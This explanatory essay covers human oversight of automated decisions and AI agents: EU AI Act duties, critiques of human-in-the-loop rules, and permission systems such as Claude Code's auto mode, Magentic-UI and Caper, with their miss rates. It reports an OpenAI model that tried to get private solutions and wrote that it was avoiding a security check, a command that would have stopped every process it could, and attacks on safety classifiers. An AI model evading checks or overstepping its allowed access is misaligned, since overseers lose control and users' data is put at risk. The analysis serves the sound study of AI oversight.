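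Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions to people. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that hid the reasons for a score from its officials would struggle to meet these duties.

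The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. An authority can't easily avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its model only sorts claims, because the exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people. The German tax filter is probably outside Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement, because the recitals exclude tax authorities' administrative work from the law enforcement category. A filter that only applies rules written by people may also not count as an AI system under the Act.

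None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list, including those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

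### Does requiring a person make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind are based on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, because they defer to algorithms too readily or overrule them in the wrong cases. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems. Once a person is formally in charge, an agency can buy a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the tool goes wrong.

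He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm, rather than let machines decide alone. The agency should first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this case before the agency could adopt the system. For the Dutch model, the agency would have had to test whether officials who were given no reasons could tell a faulty claim from a sound one.

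The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software's highest risk scores, but they had the images in front of them and years of training in reading them. Although their example can be used to argue that Green generalises too far about what people can do, it does more to support Green's demand for evidence, because it shows how much people's abilities depend on the particular job.

A stronger reply is that people do more than catch errors. A parent who disputes a repayment needs someone who will listen and can change the decision, even if officials are poor at monitoring scores. Green's evidence is a better argument against relying on officials to make a bad system safe than against the right to contest a decision afterwards.

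In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism but looks for a remedy in how institutions organise oversight. His suggestions include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and answer to others who check their work. The German rules already provide similar safeguards through random reviews, evaluation and independent audit courts. However, officials in Rhineland-Palatinate carried out the reviews so superficially that the evaluation lost much of its value. The auditors did notice and publish the problem, which a lone official at a screen could not have done.

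In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in that official's position, the human operators of automated systems, to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers rather than the person. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although a light in the control room showed only the command to close a valve, which had in fact stuck open. Elish studies how inquiries and the public assign blame, which can differ a lot from how responsible an operator feels, as examined in the firefighting experiment.

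A benefits official with an unexplained score and many claims to review is in a similar position. If the official approves a claim that later turns out to be fraudulent, the system's warning will be on record. Rejecting the claim is safer for the official, even when it is wrong for the family. Fear of blame could therefore make an official who doesn't trust the system at all behave like one with automation bias.

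Blame sometimes extends beyond the person closest to the decision. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry had found failures by ministers, parliament, officials and judges. That took years of work by lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, and most wrong decisions never get so much attention. An official can also deserve blame for approving a score without reading the file, if they had the reasons, the time and the authority to reject it.

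Holding people accountable for the threshold is easier than either criticism might suggest, because someone chose it and could report the errors it misses. German authorities have a good reason to hide which expenses trigger a flag, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to the estimated number of errors among unflagged returns or to how thoroughly officials checked the sample. Publishing this information would do little to help dishonest taxpayers avoid a flag, and would let parliament judge how well officials had set the criteria.

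## Software agents and the actions that need approval

A software agent that writes code or uses a browser can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Most are harmless, but a few could delete a company's data, spend the user's money or send private files to a stranger. To refer an action to the user, the agent shows a permission prompt describing the action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. The user set the task and knows what it is for, but is often busy with something else when the prompt appears.

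These systems predict whether an action could do harm, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the user wanted it, rather than moral sensitivity as such.

The simplest way to divide actions is a fixed list that, for example, always allows reading a file and always requires approval for uploading one. A list is easy to inspect, but it classifies actions by name, which may reveal little about their effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a common command that clears out old build files before recompiling a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it removes the source code and its whole history.

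An agent can also decide for itself to stop when it is unsure, as Anthropic trains its Claude models to do. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11 per cent of its stops were to request approval or confirmation, compared with 35 per cent to offer a choice between approaches and 21 per cent to collect diagnostic information such as test results. Claude itself classified the stops, and the study can't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

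A developer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's judgement can have a separate model rate each action before the agent carries it out. Magentic-UI and Claude Code both combine such a model with fixed lists.

### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which several agents browse the web, write code and handle files for one user. The developers labelled every type of action in advance. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while those that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, go ahead without it. A click might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so the system passes clicks and other uncertain actions to a separate language model, which decides whether they need approval.

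Under its written instructions, this judge should require approval for any action that could affect anyone's safety, be hard to undo, compromise data or privacy, or affect other people. It therefore predicts something broader than irreversibility and fairly close to moral sensitivity, but it assesses only the doubtful actions. The developers' labels determine whether all other actions need approval.

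The developers set the cut-off in words rather than as a numerical threshold. They told the judge to require approval when unsure and gave it examples, some of which conflict. For example, code that creates files nobody approved needs approval, but "creating or opening files" does not.

Users can make the system ask before every action, and can list websites that the agents may visit without asking. They can also edit the plan before work starts, watch the browser, and pause the agents or take over at any time. When the system asks for approval, however, they can only approve or refuse. Four of the 12 people in a user study wanted another option.

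Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the system misses a harmful action or asks for approval needlessly. The closest available evidence on misses is Microsoft's own test of 24 scenarios, which included risky requests, fake websites and hostile instructions hidden in web pages. None caused harm. According to the published descriptions, the agents asked permission for the risky action itself in only three scenarios. In 15 others, they drew up a new plan and waited for the user to accept it. In another, they printed the system's settings, apparently without asking, but leaked no secret keys because they were working in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, that contained none. The test is decent evidence for the combined safeguards but only weak evidence for the approval rule. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of such situations, zero failures in 24 would be compatible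 with a true failure rate of up to about 12 per cent.

The user study reports participants' opinions on needless referrals, but not how often they occurred. Six of the 12 participants thought that the agents didn't need to ask before putting something in a shopping basket, because it was low risk. Two others would rather have too many prompts than too few. Because users can disagree about whether a prompt is needed, a single cut-off set by Microsoft will annoy some of them. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues that website owners should help decide what needs approval, since a bank's requirements differ from a news site's and an agent's developer can only guess at them.

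After trying the system out, Mozannar and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells the agents to do their best before asking for help. They did not use learning to defer, because nobody has a record of when an interruption was right. They tested the agents with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. The completion rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although the agents asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. The simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, so the requests for help can't account for the whole gain.

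### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, software makes these decisions in three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead, as do those that match narrow rules the user has written.
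2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier predicts whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic wrote the classifier's instructions, which include more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and changing shared systems. Users and their organisations can edit these rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted services, but not the section that explains how to tell what a user has consented to.

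When an action is blocked, the agent first receives the reason, then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. A needless block, the counterpart of a needless referral, therefore usually makes the agent retry but takes none of the user's time.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, rates every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter flags. Anthropic's figures show how the two stages trade one kind of error for the other.

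| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous (a number chosen for illustration). The filter alone would miss one or two of the dangerous actions and needlessly block about 850 others. With both stages, the classifier would miss three or four and needlessly block about 40. Adding the second stage avoids roughly 390 needless blocks for each additional miss. That tradeoff is good if a miss wastes an afternoon, but far too harmful if it loses a customer database.

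The 17 per cent figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the code's history. A threshold on sensitivity alone would have referred that action for approval however the user had phrased the request, but it would also have interrupted users who had explicitly asked to overwrite the history.

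*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to change. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the rate as 81 per cent across 128 scenarios. Ordinary requests are usually clearer, so misses should be far rarer in normal use. But most of the misses Anthropic found also involved unclear consent, so the independent result looks like an extreme version of a real weakness.

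Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful review of changes to important systems, but it made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

### How people use permission prompts

Anthropic justified the new default by arguing that people were hardly reviewing anything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they give plans more thought, although they may also reject plans as a matter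 of taste.

A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

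Having testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would also have helped little. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and testers had refused only six of those. Adding their review would therefore have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people might do better when their own work is at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, and it sells the product that performed better. Still, the gap is very large, and participants in the firefighting experiment also seldom took back the decisions that the agent should have referred to them.

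Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings they saw repeatedly. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

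Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

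In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

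The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but many interruptions look like ordinary management of the work. The study also compares people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

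Independent researchers have only begun to study these choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* says that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to perform. Most of the figures on approval habits therefore come from one company's data about its own product.

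### When harmless steps add up

Magentic-UI and Claude Code decide one action at a time whether to ask for approval. Suppose each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and a person must approve any action with a chance above 1 per cent. The agent would not ask for approval, but over 500 independent actions the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the threshold were low enough to catch these actions, a person would have to approve all 500.

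Steps can also combine to cause a harm that none would cause alone. An agent might look up some customers to answer a question, copy the answer into a report and publish the report on the company's website. Each step is routine, but together they disclose private data. A rating of the last step can reflect this only if it takes the earlier ones into account.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which an internal model, able to work alone for very long periods, tried to obtain other systems' private solutions while solving a problem. A security check blocked it, and it continued with other steps. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. The case mostly supports this conclusion, but the model wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning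 that it was trying to avoid the check. A supervisor reading those comments would not have needed to see the whole sequence to notice the problem.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done in a session. If the monitor predicts that the agent is crossing a safety boundary or a limit the user set, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

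To test the monitor and other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all "low-severity", but it gives no rates. The model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way again, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards contributed. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. In July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious breach of the safeguards.

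A person can also review the whole sequence of actions by approving a plan, and the rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people take plans seriously. But a plan is only a forecast of what the agent will do, and Mozannar and colleagues often found the agents doing more within a step than its description implied. In YoloFS, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues tested, the agent works on a staged copy of the files, and the person reviews the accumulated changes at the end, before they take effect. Reviewing at the end can work well for files, but it is too late for an email that the agent has already sent.

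Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, so it can evaluate a step partly in context. The rule about three blocks in a row or 20 in a session also depends on more than a single action, but it counts only blocks, so it never brings in a person when every step passes.

### Agents that rate their own actions

In the firefighting experiment, a fixed formula produced the sensitivity score and the participants could see its inputs. When a language-model agent rates its own actions, the same model chooses the action, judges the risk and often writes the description that the person reads, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy may rate deleting it as low risk and delete it without asking. If it does ask, it will ask for permission to delete a test database. The requests that reach the supervisor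 will seem sensible, and the supervisor cannot know what they leave out unless someone randomly checks the actions the agent took without asking.

Anthropic's remedy is to give the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's actions. The software removes Claude's messages and the results of its actions, so Claude can't persuade the classifier that a deletion is safe. Anthropic reports that the classifier did worse on its test of real dangerous actions when Anthropic put the removed text back. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

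Removing the text also removes useful information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The agent's words can also reveal wrongdoing, as they did in OpenAI's case. Anthropic accepts this and regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to the classifier. The classifier in Anthropic's published test was also a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's misunderstandings even without reading the agent's explanations.

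A classifier can get the missing facts from the computer instead of the agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

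Wu and colleagues go further with Caper, a system that runs a command in a sandbox before a separate model decides whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changes, which protected data it reads and which connections it attempts, and gives the model a short report. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

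Of 682 programming tasks with a built-in danger, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems. On another 102 tasks, where the harm lay inside a tool that the command called, the rate was 7.8 per cent with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the others. Each of these 102 tasks had a harmless twin with an identical command, and Caper blocked 1 per cent of the twins. Approvers that read only text tended to block both the dangerous command and its twin. They failed the tracking condition for meaningful human control because their answer did not change with the relevant facts.

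The developers tested their own system and built the second set of tasks themselves. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so auto mode's scores don't represent the product that Anthropic sells. Caper also depends on being able to reverse whatever a command did, which is why Wu and colleagues cut the sandbox off from the network. Caper can record that a command tried to send something, but it can't try out a payment or an email and then take it back.
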